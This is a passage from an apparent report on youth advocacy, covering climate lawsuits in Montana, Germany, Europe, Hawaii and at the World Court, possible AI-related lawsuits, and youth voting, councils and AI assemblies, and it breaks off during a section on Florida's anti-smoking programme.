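The plaintiffs in Held v. Montana also had a specific law to challenge. Since 2011, Montana had barred its agencies from considering effects beyond the state's borders when reviewing projects such as coal mines and power stations, and the agencies had stopped counting greenhouse gases. Sixteen young people sued in March 2020, won at trial in 2023, and won again on appeal in December 2024.

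In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court based standing on the violation of the plaintiffs' constitutional right, not on the harm from climate change itself. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove only that the law stopped agencies from examining emissions that threatened that right, not that striking down the law would cool Montana. The court rejected the state's argument that its emissions were too small to matter worldwide, comparing it to jumping off a bridge because everyone else had.

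The Montana plaintiffs asked for a statewide plan to cut emissions and an expert to check it, the kind of order the Juliana plaintiffs had wanted, but the trial judge dismissed that request early on as beyond the court's authority. The plaintiffs still won, but according to the Montana Supreme Court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024), the six judges in the majority left it to later cases to decide whether any particular project needs a greenhouse gas analysis. The seventh judge thought the plaintiffs had no standing, because their injury was no different from everyone else's and they had not challenged a specific permit.

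The case also put pressure on the plaintiffs. The state wanted a psychiatrist to question eight of them about drug use, school performance and past trauma. The courts refused, but anyone recruiting teenagers as plaintiffs should warn them that the other side may request similar questioning.

Montana's legislature responded within months, passing several bills in 2025. House Bill 285 bars officials from using an environmental review to refuse a permit or attach conditions to it. Senate Bill 221 requires agencies to leave "upstream" and "downstream" emissions out of their reviews, the Flathead Beacon reported. For a coal mine, the downstream emissions come from burning the coal, which accounts for most of the total. House Bill 291 bars the state from setting stricter air standards than the federal government's. Now that the Environmental Protection Agency has withdrawn the finding behind most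 federal climate rules, the bill may leave Montana unable to limit greenhouse gases at all.

The plaintiffs first asked the state's highest court to hear a challenge to the new laws directly. The court declined in December 2025 because they had shown no urgency and had waited seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Montana Top Court Declines Youth Climate Challenges to State Law* (2025). Sixteen young people, 13 of them from the original case, then sued in a lower court in January 2026, according to their lawyers at Our Children's Trust in *Montana Youth Enforce Supreme Court Climate Victory*.

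Another 2025 law lets a bill's sponsor join any lawsuit challenging the bill and move the case to a court in the sponsor's district. The speaker of Montana's house tried to use the law to move the new case to a court more than seven hours' drive away, but a judge refused in June 2026 (Drew, 2026, *Court won’t move climate lawsuit to eastern Montana*). Six years after they first sued, the plaintiffs had a strong statement of their rights but were back in a trial court arguing about what it required.

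### Germany sends a law back to parliament

Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but set no limits for later years. Young people, including Luisa Neubauer of Fridays for Future, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, along with other claimants, some of whom lived in Bangladesh and Nepal.

They lost on their main argument, that the state had failed to protect them from climate change. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that the legislature had wide discretion over how to protect people and had not exceeded it. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* incorrectly reports that the law violated the right to life and physical integrity.

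The claimants won by arguing that the 2019 law threatened their future freedom. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so Germany can emit only a limited further amount and still do its share under the Paris Agreement. The law would have let the country use up most of that amount by 2030. Because the constitution requires the state to stop warming eventually, later governments would then have had to make drastic cuts quickly. Driving, heating and most other activities still produce emissions, so these cuts would have restricted almost every kind of freedom for people who were young in 2021. The judges held that the legislature had to spread the burden more fairly over time.

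This argument is clever because it relies on a legal injury that had already begun. The claimants only had to show that a law already in force was using up the emissions they would need later, not predict which of them would suffer in a heatwave.

The court also chose a remedy it could supervise. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set rules for the period after 2030, and left the figures to the politicians. Parliament acted in less than two months. It brought the deadline for climate neutrality forward to 2045, added a target of an 88% emissions cut by 2040, and raised the 2030 target to 65%, which the judges had not demanded. An election was due that September and the Greens had been polling very well, so fear of losing votes probably partly explains why parliament moved so quickly and did more than the court required.

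In 2024 parliament weakened the law, so that ministers whose sector exceeded its yearly limit no longer had to produce an emergency programme if Germany as a whole was on course. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Neubauer, have since brought a new case. International IDEA still listed the 2021 ruling as "implemented" in April 2026. That is correct as far as the judges' order goes, but it doesn't mean Germany is cutting emissions fast enough to meet its targets.

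In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court used reasoning similar to the German court's when it ruled for young claimants and others because the country's climate law had no targets for 2031 to 2049.

### Six Portuguese claimants and 2,000 Swiss women

Six young people from Portugal, aged 8 to 21, sued Portugal and 32 other countries at the European Court of Human Rights in 2020, after forest fires in Portugal had killed more than a hundred people. The court rejected their case, Duarte Agostinho, in April 2024 without considering whether any government had done too little about climate change.

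The claimants did not live in or under the control of the other 32 countries, and the judges refused to hold a government responsible to people abroad just because its emissions cross borders. The claimants had also skipped the Portuguese courts, although the European court normally hears a complaint only after national courts have had a chance to deal with it. Their lawyers argued, correctly, that separate cases in 33 countries would take far too long, but the judges refused to make an exception.

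On the same day, the court ruled in favour of KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. It held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life by failing to set adequate limits on emissions. The women had sued only their own government and had first spent about four years losing in the Swiss courts. They could also point to a present danger, since older women are especially likely to die in heatwaves.

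However, age mattered less than the rules on who could sue. Four of the women had also complained as individuals, but the court rejected their complaints because none had shown that she was severely enough affected. Only the association had standing. Germany's constitutional court did the opposite, accepting complaints from individuals and rejecting those from two environmental associations. A youth group therefore has to find out who can sue in its own country before choosing the public faces of its case.

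The Swiss women have also had trouble getting their country to comply. In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough. A committee of European governments supervises how the judgment is carried out, but it can't pass Swiss laws.

### A settlement in Hawaii

In 2022, thirteen young people sued Hawaii's transport department, relying on the right to a clean and healthful environment in the state's constitution. The state settled in June 2024, days before the trial. It agreed to decarbonise its transport system by 2045, according to Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Appeal in Climate Change Lawsuit*.

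The settlement gave the plaintiffs several terms that judges elsewhere had refused to order. The department had to write a plan within a year, spend at least $40 million on charging points for electric vehicles by 2030, and set up a council of young people to advise it. The trial court can hear disputes about the agreement until 2045 or until the state meets the goal. A judge can enforce these detailed terms without worrying about the separation of powers because the government agreed to them.

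Hawaii's settlement was easier to reach because the state already shared the plaintiffs' aim. It had set a target of net-zero emissions by 2045 several years earlier, and its governor welcomed the agreement. The state also had reason to fear losing, because its highest court had recognised a right to a life-sustaining climate in 2023. Montana's government disagreed with its young plaintiffs about the goal, so it would have been unlikely to settle on these terms. Governors who did not sign Hawaii's agreement will have to carry out its most difficult promises, on flights and shipping between the islands.

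### How the students reached the World Court

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, often called the World Court, is the main court of the United Nations. Only governments can sue or be sued there, but the UN General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion, which is a formal answer to a legal question. Unlike a judgment, it is not binding. The Assembly can request an opinion by majority vote, and no country has a veto.

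In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began campaigning for such an opinion on climate change. The idea came from a course in which their lecturer had asked them to look for legal ways to push governments to act. They founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and wrote to the leaders of the Pacific island states. Vishal Prasad, who now directs the group, says in Amnesty International's *For us, almost everything is at stake* that people often dismiss young people's proposals as naive. The students' proposal was practical, because they needed only one government to put the question forward.

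Vanuatu took up the cause in 2021 and spent 18 months gathering support from other countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates*. In March 2023 the Assembly agreed to the request without a vote, with more than 130 countries as co-sponsors. It asked the court what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm. The request was easy to support because it accused no one. Large emitters could let it through and argue about the answer later, as many did at the hearings in December 2024. The case drew 96 countries and 11 international organisations, a record for an advisory opinion.

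The judges gave a unanimous opinion in July 2025. They rejected several large emitters' argument that only the climate treaties apply, and held that states also have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, as well as duties under human rights law. They found that governments are not completely free to choose their climate targets under the Paris Agreement, and that a state may break the law by failing to control fossil fuel production, for instance by granting it licences and subsidies. A state that breaks the law in this way must stop, and may have to compensate those it has harmed if they can show a sufficiently direct link between its conduct and their losses.

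### Who deserves the credit

The students chose the court and the type of case, and they started lobbying two years before any government adopted the plan. They also persuaded youth groups on other continents to lobby their own governments. Their campaign began as strictly youth-led, which is rare among the efforts described here.

They could not have done the rest on their own, because it was Vanuatu that had a seat in the Assembly and diplomats who could trade drafts with other countries. An international legal team led by Blue Ocean Law, a firm based in Guam, worked on the question and the arguments. The wording mattered because the court could have answered a vague question vaguely.

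The World Court would probably have received a request for a climate opinion eventually without the students, but they can fairly claim that it came earlier, and from Vanuatu, because of them. Palau and the Marshall Islands had tried to get an opinion from the court in 2011 and 2012 and gave up when they could not find enough support, so a government's backing was not enough on its own. But Vanuatu was already looking for legal options, and its foreign minister had talked in 2018 about suing fossil fuel companies and the countries that support them. Governments also asked two other international courts for climate opinions in 2022 and 2023.

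Most accounts of the campaign come from the students and their allies, who have an interest in presenting it as the work of 27 people in a classroom. The dates support their account, though, and most youth campaigns lack that kind of evidence.

### What a non-binding opinion has changed

Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly for a resolution endorsing the opinion. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* reports that the United States tried to have the resolution withdrawn. The Assembly rejected two amendments and passed it on 20 May 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) records 141 votes in favour, 8 against and 28 abstentions, with 16 members not voting. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion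 on climate change*. No government had forced a vote in 2023, when the Assembly asked the Court for the opinion, but some governments did not like the consequences of the Court's answer.

The resolution repeats the court's main findings, including that a country doesn't necessarily stop being a state if the sea covers its territory. It also calls for a UN report in 2027, according to Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). This follow-up is weak, and Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the resolution, complained that the process cannot assess whether any country is complying or decide who is responsible for harm.

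International IDEA nevertheless calls the endorsement a "structural shift" from political choice to legal duty. National courts have provided some evidence for this. In September 2025 a Canadian federal court cited the opinion when it held that two Wet'suwet'en houses, groups within an Indigenous nation, could go ahead with a claim against Canada's climate policy, according to IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court*. The court did not decide whether Canada had broken the law.

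So far, the opinion has given other claimants a better argument. No government is known to have cut its emissions because of it, but it dates only from July 2025. It is also of little use against the United States, whose courts rarely apply international law of this kind to federal policy. The students won the opinion they asked for, but like the campaigners for the nuclear ban treaty, they now depend on others to act on it.

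### What an AI case would need

Families have already taken AI companies to court. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, a judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025.

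In these suits, parents seek damages from a company because, they say, a particular product injured a particular child. Standing is not a problem for them, and they can rely on ordinary law about negligence and dangerous products. The hard part is proving that the chatbot caused the death. Such suits can change a product. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, though politicians and regulators were pressing it too. But a family can settle at any time, and often should, and a private settlement leaves no ruling for the next family to use and no rule for the rest of the industry.

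A suit to change policy would ask a court to make a government regulate AI, or to stop companies from training dangerous models. The Raines' case is partly a suit of this kind, because they also asked for age checks and parental controls. A young person who wanted to go further, for example by forcing the government to guard against a loss of human control over AI, would need three things that the climate plaintiffs had in at least some places.

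**A right.** No American constitution guarantees safe technology the way Montana's guarantees a healthy environment. A 2025 Montana law instead protects people's right to use computing power, including for AI. Constitutional rights also bind governments, not companies. Under the new California and New York laws on frontier AI developers, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Young people could ask for a private right to sue in the next bill, though companies would fight it hard.

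The Juliana judges accepted injuries from floods and water shortages that had already happened. But they also wrote that destroying the whole republic would injure all citizens equally, so nobody would have standing to sue over it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has the same problem, and it gets worse as the feared harm gets larger. The German argument that today's emissions use up future freedom might help in a country with a suitable constitution, but it relied on emissions that scientists could count, and no one can yet say how much future freedom a new AI model uses up.

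AI plaintiffs seem better able than climate plaintiffs to identify a responsible party, because there are so few frontier AI developers. That helps once a known model has done harm, but before then a plaintiff would have to guess which company will cause the accident. Suits against companies over a shared risk also have a poor record. Setzer and Higham found that courts have started to hear cases that seek damages for contributing to climate change, or an end to high-emitting activities, but none has yet led to an order to pay or to change behaviour.

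Lawsuits that accuse a company of misleading people succeed much more often. Claimants have won more than 65% of decided cases about false or exaggerated climate claims, according to Setzer and Higham. A paying customer could bring the same kind of case against an AI company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests show otherwise. Such cases could make companies more careful about what they promise, though they would not stop a dangerous model. A group with no case of its own can also file a brief in someone else's, as Encode did over OpenAI's restructuring.

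The General Assembly could also ask the World Court what international law requires of states that allow dangerous AI, and a small country could sponsor the question, as Vanuatu did for climate. But the climate opinion rested on treaties that nearly every country had joined and on decades of agreed science. AI has neither, and judges can only say what the law already is. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the court could not decide whether a state may use them when its survival is at stake, and nuclear powers have quoted that passage ever since. If the Assembly asks about AI too early, the answer could give AI companies and the governments that protect them a similar passage to quote.

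The most promising AI case for young people may be the legal challenge that Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old pupil in London, threatened to bring against the exam regulator Ofqual after its algorithm lowered A-level grades in August 2020. He could rely on existing British law about data protection and fair decisions by public bodies. The lowered grades were already harming pupils, and a court could have ordered Ofqual to regrade them. The government gave in before the case reached a judge, so his arguments were never tested in court.

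## Getting a permanent seat: delegates, councils, assemblies and the vote

Pupils had no say while Ofqual was designing its grading algorithm in 2020, so they could object only after it had marked them down. A lasting formal role might have let them object earlier. Young people have gained many such roles, from observers at UN conferences to voters, but some carry far more power than others.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example |
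|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Speak, submit papers, give advice | Youth organisations at the UN climate talks |
| Proposing text | Put wording in front of the people who decide | Encode as co-sponsor of Californian bills |
| Voting | Cast one vote among others | Austrians aged 16 and 17 |
| Controlling money | Decide how to spend a budget | Young people in Boston, with $1 million a year |
| Blocking a decision | Stop something from going ahead | Florida's teenage board, with its veto over advertisements |

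This order is approximate. An Austrian 16-year-old has one vote among more than six million, which gives them much less influence than Encode had in negotiations over a bill. The subject also matters, because a veto over anti-smoking advertisements gives no influence over AI.

### Observers at the United Nations

Youth organisations have attended the UN's yearly climate conferences since the first one in 1995. Their official group, YOUNGO, gained provisional recognition in 2009 and full status in 2011. According to PCAN, a British network for local climate action, this status entitles them to make statements, submit papers, hold events and meet senior UN officials. Robert Bosch Academy's *Mechanisms and Perceptions in Strengthening Youth in Climate Decision-Making* points out that youth organisations do not negotiate the text. YOUNGO's power is therefore mostly to present its views.

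Most YOUNGO members are volunteers, and its two elected coordinators are unpaid. Few members can afford to attend every year, so negotiators keep meeting new people. Until 2017, under-18s could attend on only one day of each conference. The conferences now have a pavilion for children and young people, but Youth Democracy Cohort, a network that promotes young people's part in politics, notes that it is far from the rooms where governments negotiate. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the 2023 conference, created a "Youth Climate Champion" to link young people with the conference's leaders, and gave the job to one of its own ministers.

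YOUNGO has had some influence on the part of the talks that covers climate education and public participation. Negotiators there have taken young people seriously when they proposed constructive amendments, but this was not true on every other subject. For example, youth groups and many others wanted the binding articles of the 2015 Paris Agreement to mention fairness between generations, but governments put it in the preamble, which creates no duty.

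Young people may have more success with their own governments than in international negotiations, because a national ministry can adopt a proposal without the consent of almost 200 countries. Several recommendations from Indonesia's youth delegation appeared in the country's 2022 climate pledge, after the delegation had trained its members in negotiation and collected evidence from affected communities. The overlap doesn't prove that the government included them because of the delegation.

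Kang and Orsini, in *Flexible Networks Asserting Agency*, searched the participant lists of the first 27 conferences for youth organisations and delegates. They found more than 500 young participants at every conference since 2015. They also mapped which organisations shared conference badges or held events together, and concluded that young people had built networks across rich and poor countries. The maps don't show whether any government changed its position.

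The UN General Assembly's 2019 resolution on youth, disarmament and non-proliferation gave young people even less. It encourages governments to involve them in discussions about weapons but gives them no seat. South Korea proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote and renewed it in 2021 and 2023. The UN's disarmament office has since run training courses and picked ten "youth champions" from thousands of applicants, and in 2022 Japan promised $10 million for a fund to train young leaders. These efforts may produce better-informed campaigners and diplomats, but they haven't put young people into arms negotiations, of which there have been very few.

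### Voting at 16

In 2007 Austria became the first country in the European Union to let 16-year-olds vote in national elections. *Voting at 16* (Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger, 2012) used an Austrian survey taken before the 2009 European Parliament election to test a common objection to a lower voting age, that teenagers know too little to choose well. Respondents under 18 were less likely to say they would vote, but they were about as good as older voters at choosing parties that matched their views.

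A Norwegian trial was less encouraging. Twenty municipalities let 16-year-olds vote in the 2011 local elections. Bergh (2013) found that these voters were less politically mature than people over 18, and that being allowed to vote had not closed the gap.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from Scotland, where 16-year-olds first voted in the 2014 independence referendum. Eichhorn and Huebner (2023) found that Scots who had been able to vote at 16 were still voting at higher rates in their twenties than those who had to wait until 18. A likely reason is that most 16-year-olds live with their parents and go to school, where other people encourage them to vote, while many 18-year-olds have just moved away.

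Higher turnout doesn't necessarily change policy. The British government announced in 2025 that it would lower the voting age to 16 for all elections, but 16- and 17-year-olds would make up only about 3% of the electorate. There is little research on how voting at 16 affects policy. The closest good evidence comes from American states that let teenagers register before they are old enough to vote. Bertocchi and colleagues found that this raised turnout among young adults, and that the states then spent more on higher education. Politicians seem to respond to young voters, at least on a subject that most young voters care about.

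New young voters may not agree with campaigners. Germany let 16-year-olds vote in the European election of 2024, five years after the largest school strikes. The Greens won about 11% of the vote among under-25s, down from about a third in 2019, and the far-right AfD won about 16%.

The campaign for the vote can also fail after winning in court. In 2022 a youth-led group in New Zealand, Make It 16, persuaded the Supreme Court to declare that a voting age of 18 was unjustified age discrimination. The declaration did not change the law. The government introduced a bill to lower the age for local elections only, but a new government withdrew it in January 2024.

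### Real power on smaller bodies

Young people have gained stronger powers in places that attract less attention. In Howard County, Maryland, pupils elect a student member of the school board, who votes alongside seven adults. In late 2020 the student's votes helped produce 4–4 ties that blocked proposals to reopen schools during the pandemic. Two parents sued, arguing that a minor elected by minors could not hold such a post. Maryland's highest court upheld the student member's right to vote in a 2022 ruling.

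Boston has let young residents decide how to spend $1 million of its capital budget each year since 2014. They collect ideas, work with city staff to turn them into costed projects, and vote. The first projects they chose included laptops for high schools and improvements to parks. The $1 million is a small share of the city's yearly budget, which runs to billions.

At the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, government officials and 30 representatives of youth organisations jointly control the youth programme and its budget. This arrangement dates from the early 1970s and probably gives young people a stronger position than they have in any other international body. It covers only the youth programme, however, and a separate committee of government negotiators wrote the Council's 2024 treaty on AI.

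A group that wants influence over technology should find out which body makes the decision before asking for a seat. American school boards can set rules for AI in classrooms, so a student vote on a school board may help an AI campaign more than a place on a national youth council.

### Offices for people not yet born

People who don't exist yet can't vote, but some countries have appointed officials to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review a public body's work and recommend changes, but can't overrule or fine it. The body must follow the recommendations or publish its reasons for not doing so.

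The best-known case is a motorway around the city of Newport, which would have cost at least £1.4 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that building it would be incompatible with the law. The planning inspector recommended the road anyway, but First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it in June 2019. He cited the cost and said he gave environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. Howe's objection may have made the cancellation easier to defend, but the cost alone might have stopped the road.

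The law is hard to enforce in court. When residents used it in 2019 to challenge a school closure, a judge called its main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let that argument proceed.

Two other countries gave such offices more power and then took it away. Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay a bill by demanding time to examine it. Parliament let the post lapse in 2006 after one term. Hungary's commissioner, appointed in 2008, could take cases to court and call on polluters to stop, but a 2012 reform reduced the post to deputy ombudsman. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an office able to obstruct a government needs strong defenders. None of these offices gives power to young people, since governments or parliaments choose the commissioner.

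### Canada's youth assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, selected partly by lottery, to study a subject and recommend policy. In *Gen(Z)AI*, Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues (2026) describe one they ran for Canadians aged 17 to 23. Two university centres organised it, with funding from two foundations and the research organisation CIFAR.

The organisers recruited across the country and used a lottery to choose 100 people who reflected Canada's regions, languages and population. This is much better than inviting well-known young activists. The lottery probably still favoured people with some interest in AI, because it could only select people who had agreed to take part.

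The participants met in four forums of about 25 people between November 2025 and March 2026. The Toronto forum discussed chatbots, Montreal the reliability of information, Vancouver privacy and Halifax age checks. Each forum began with an online day of talks and questions, which all 100 participants could attend, followed by two days of discussion in person. Groups of five to seven listed their values and worries, then drafted recommendations and displayed them for the whole forum to read and vote on. The forum combined and edited the drafts, then voted again. A recommendation needed at least 90% support.

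The forums produced 17 proposals. Participants in Toronto wanted companies to let users decide how responsive and conversational a chatbot is, because they thought chatbots flattered people to keep them talking. They also asked for a new public body to audit AI systems and handle complaints. Participants in Montreal wanted people to have copyright over their own likeness, and those in Vancouver asked for strict limits on using personal data for new purposes. Participants in Halifax proposed a digital token that would prove someone's age to an AI platform without revealing who they were.

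The 90% threshold applied within each forum, so a recommendation could pass with about 23 votes, even though it looks like the settled view of 100 people. Such a high threshold also removes most points of disagreement. The Halifax forum warned that keeping young people off social media could push them towards more dangerous sites, but its recommendations neither endorse nor reject a ban for under-16s.

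The organisers had also chosen the four subjects before anyone met. None of the 17 recommendations deals directly with losing control of advanced AI, but an assembly with different subjects might have produced some that did. Hayes and colleagues may be right that debates about catastrophic risk have drawn attention away from AI systems already in use, but the results cannot show how much young Canadians worry about losing control of advanced AI.

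Participants presented their work in Ottawa on 30 April 2026. The Canadian radio station CJME reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the recommendations on chatbots and said the government was "looking closely" at them. A senator who sponsored the event congratulated the participants in the chamber the same day, according to the Senate of Canada's *Senators’ Statements — Gen(Z)AI* (2026). Neither Solomon nor the senator promised a formal reply.

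Six weeks later the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which overlaps with the assembly's requests. The right-hand column comes from the summary the Government of Canada (2026) published with the bill.

| The assembly's recommendations | Bill C-34 as introduced |
|---|---|
| An independent body to enforce AI safety standards and take complaints | A Digital Safety Commission covering social media and chatbots |
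| Labels on AI-generated content, and a way to hide it | Labels on social media; the summary mentions no way to hide the content |
| User control over how conversational a chatbot is | General duties to reduce risk and protect children |
| Anonymous age checks for generative AI | A minimum age of 16 for social media accounts |

The overlap is weak evidence of influence. An earlier bill, which died in January 2025, had already proposed a Digital Safety Commission. Its definition of a regulated service left out chatbots, and the organisers had urged the government to include them next time. But ministers were already considering rules for chatbots when the participants came to Ottawa, and six weeks is too short to draft a bill of this size. The early forums' proposals had been online for months, so officials could have used them. The government's list of consultations includes an unnamed citizens'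 assembly on "democratic expression and protecting youth online", but this doesn't establish whether the proposals influenced the bill.

Parliament was still considering the bill in early December. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) describes appearing before the committee examining it, where he discussed the ban for under-16s and the many questions left to later regulations. Geist, a law professor, had been an expert speaker at the Halifax forum. The regulations may be the participants' best remaining chance to influence the rules, because the new commission will have to decide what counts as a safe chatbot design, and the Toronto forum has a proposal ready.

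### Ninety-eight students write rules for schools

In July 2026, 98 high-school students from all 50 American states spent three days in Boston writing rules for AI in schools (Langreo, 2026, *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes*). They met in a full-size replica of the US Senate chamber and followed a version of the Senate's procedure. AASA's *Students from All 50 States Approve AI Policy Recommendations* (2026) says the students submitted proposals beforehand, then revised them in committees and debated amendments. More than 50 students gave speeches before the final vote, and the rules passed 82 to 16.

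AASA's *Students from All 50 States Produce National Framework for AI* (2026) reports that the framework would bar students of any age from using AI to write assignments or make art for them. From the ninth grade, at about 14, they could use it for brainstorming, studying and editing, but only with a teacher's permission. Schools could not rely on AI alone to grade or punish anyone, and students accused of cheating with AI could appeal to human reviewers. High-school students who refused to use AI would get a different assignment.

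Unlike the Canadian assembly, the students decided by simple majority, so they could settle disagreements and publish how many voted against. About one in six opposed the final text. But two students from a state can't represent all its teenagers, and those who give up a summer weekend to debate AI policy are unlikely to be typical.

Adults set the subject and ran the event. The organisers were Day of AI, an education charity; MIT RAISE, the programme that started the charity; AASA, which represents school superintendents; and the Edward M. Kennedy Institute, which owns the replica chamber. MIT RAISE also thanked several supporters, including the software company MathWorks and the advertising technology company Rokt. One of the students' rules would require lessons about AI before children use digital devices at school, and Day of AI supplies such lessons for free. This is a reason to publish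 the drafts the students started from, though it doesn't show that anyone steered them.

Schools are not required to follow the rules. AASA planned to send them to more than 10,000 school leaders and to hold webinars and school visits at which the students would explain their reasoning. The audience is well chosen because superintendents can propose policies to their boards. Counting the districts that adopt a specific rule, such as the right of appeal, and cite the students as a source would measure uptake far better than counting the people who receive the document.

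### The UN's AI dialogue and the companies' councils

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it the year before as a forum where governments and "relevant stakeholders" discuss AI but do not pass rules. Youth organisations can take part as stakeholders, but the founding resolution gives young people no reserved seat and no vote.

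The Dialogue produced a new coalition on children's rights and AI. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reports that 17 countries and six UN bodies had joined. Neither the United States nor China was among the 17. Members promised to include children's views in the design and oversight of AI systems, and to treat this as a legal obligation rather than a consultation exercise. The obligation comes from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which entitles children to have their views heard and given due weight. The Convention binds governments, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has never ratified it.

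Technology companies have set up councils of their own. In 2024 Snap, which makes Snapchat, chose 18 American teenagers for a council on digital wellbeing. They advise the company but have no vote on its products. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed eight adult experts to a new council on wellbeing and AI, but the company remains responsible for its decisions.

Companies can give outsiders real power. Anthropic set up a trust whose members, who hold no shares in the company, can elect a majority of its board. A youth council doesn't need that much authority, but a company could let one see test results before releasing a product for teenagers, or let it delay the release until managers have answered its objections in writing. Young people invited to join a company's council could ask for either power before accepting.

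### How to recognise a token seat

At an April 2026 meeting hosted by Wilton Park, a British government agency, young people discussed their experience of AI policymaking with officials and companies. Wilton Park's *Young people’s trust and participation* (2026) reports that many had found their role tokenistic. Organisers kept inviting the same individuals, which put pressure on them and narrowed the range of views. Some questions they got in public were irrelevant or inappropriate. They wanted proper briefings beforehand and follow-up meetings.

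YOUNGO's members leave just as they start to understand the negotiations, so inviting the same people repeatedly can be useful. A council could choose its members by lottery, as Canada's assembly did, to avoid always drawing on the same people, and keep them for two or three years so they have time to learn.

A requirement that officials reply to recommendations is easy to check, but few youth bodies have one. Without it, an official can praise a report and never mention it again. Senators held an inquiry into a different Canadian youth assembly's report, on climate change, but a Senate inquiry is a debate that ends without a vote. The Progressives' *Final Report of the Canadian Youth Climate Assembly* reprints a serious speech about the assembly's findings. Even a requirement to reply doesn't guarantee action. Ireland's government had promised to answer each recommendation of its Constitutional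 Convention, and in 2013 it agreed to hold a referendum on voting at 16. It dropped the plan two years later, though everyone could see that it had broken a promise.

Funding also affects who can take a seat. Participants at Wilton Park asked for a funded national board of young people on digital technology, with members from every part of the United Kingdom and every social class. If members have to pay their own fares, most will come from families who can afford it. For this reason, YOUNGO's spokespeople are usually from fairly privileged backgrounds, even though the group tries hard to be representative.

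Timing may matter more than any of these. The Canadian participants complained that officials typically ask young people for their views after making the basic decisions. Hayes and colleagues found this especially common in discussions of age checks, where politicians often invoke children's safety but rarely involve children in designing the rules. A young person invited to a consultation can ask which decisions are still open.

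### When a weak seat is worth having

Young delegates can benefit from a seat even when it carries no power. Thew, Middlemiss and Paavola followed young participants in the climate talks for several years and found that the talks gave newcomers an accessible way into the field (*Does youth participation increase the democratic legitimacy of UNFCCC-orchestrated global climate change*, 2021). Some YOUNGO members have gone on to work for governments, UN agencies and large environmental groups, where they may have more influence than they had as youth delegates, though the youth group loses them.

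Young participants also use the conferences to learn how negotiations work and to find out what is happening in rooms they can't enter. Kang and Orsini describe how groups without accreditation get in with badges borrowed from other organisations. A shared badge costs almost nothing, and it can put a student in the same corridor as the official responsible for a paragraph of the text. That access is more useful if the student has brought alternative wording.

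These benefits come with drawbacks. A volunteer who spends two weeks at a conference can't lobby a ministry at home during that time, and an institution can use a photograph of its youth council to suggest that young people support its decisions. A group could limit both problems by joining for one year, publishing its requests and the institution's answers, and leaving if the institution didn't answer.

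## Keeping funding, independence and members after the first success

Teenage anti-smoking activists in Florida could veto the state's anti-smoking advertisements, which is more power than most youth councils get. They lost that power within about five years, while youth smoking in the state was still falling.

Governor Chiles died in December 1998. His successor, Jeb Bush, asked the legislature for about $61 million for the programme's second year, but the state House proposed no funding. The two chambers settled on $45.2 million, some of it for other projects, such as the American Heart Association's youth fitness programme. Bush vetoed several of these projects, but their money did not go back to the anti-smoking work. Givel and Glantz (1999), in *Tobacco Industry Political Power and Influence in Florida From 1979 to 1999*, put what remained at $38.7 million. The figures below come from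 Kennedy and colleagues, who also subtract $1.9 million for outside projects that survived the veto.

| Budget year ending in June | Money left for the programme |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $70.5 million |
| 2000 | $36.8 million |
| 2001 | $39.9 million |
| 2002 | $27.3 million |
| 2003 | $37.0 million |
| 2004 | $1.0 million |

Good results and public support did not protect the programme from cuts. In its first year, the share of Florida teenagers who smoked fell from 23.3% to 20.9%. In polls, 57% of the public wanted no cuts, and another 30% supported only the small cut Bush had proposed. In 2000 John Thrasher, the speaker of the House, argued that the programme did not need more money because it was still getting results with less. But smoking can keep falling for some years after advertisements stop, so those results did not show that the cuts were harmless.

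According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay (2003), Florida collected about $440 million from the tobacco settlement in 2003 and gave the programme $1 million. The programme's state staff fell from more than 100 people to ten.

### Why the programme's defenders lost

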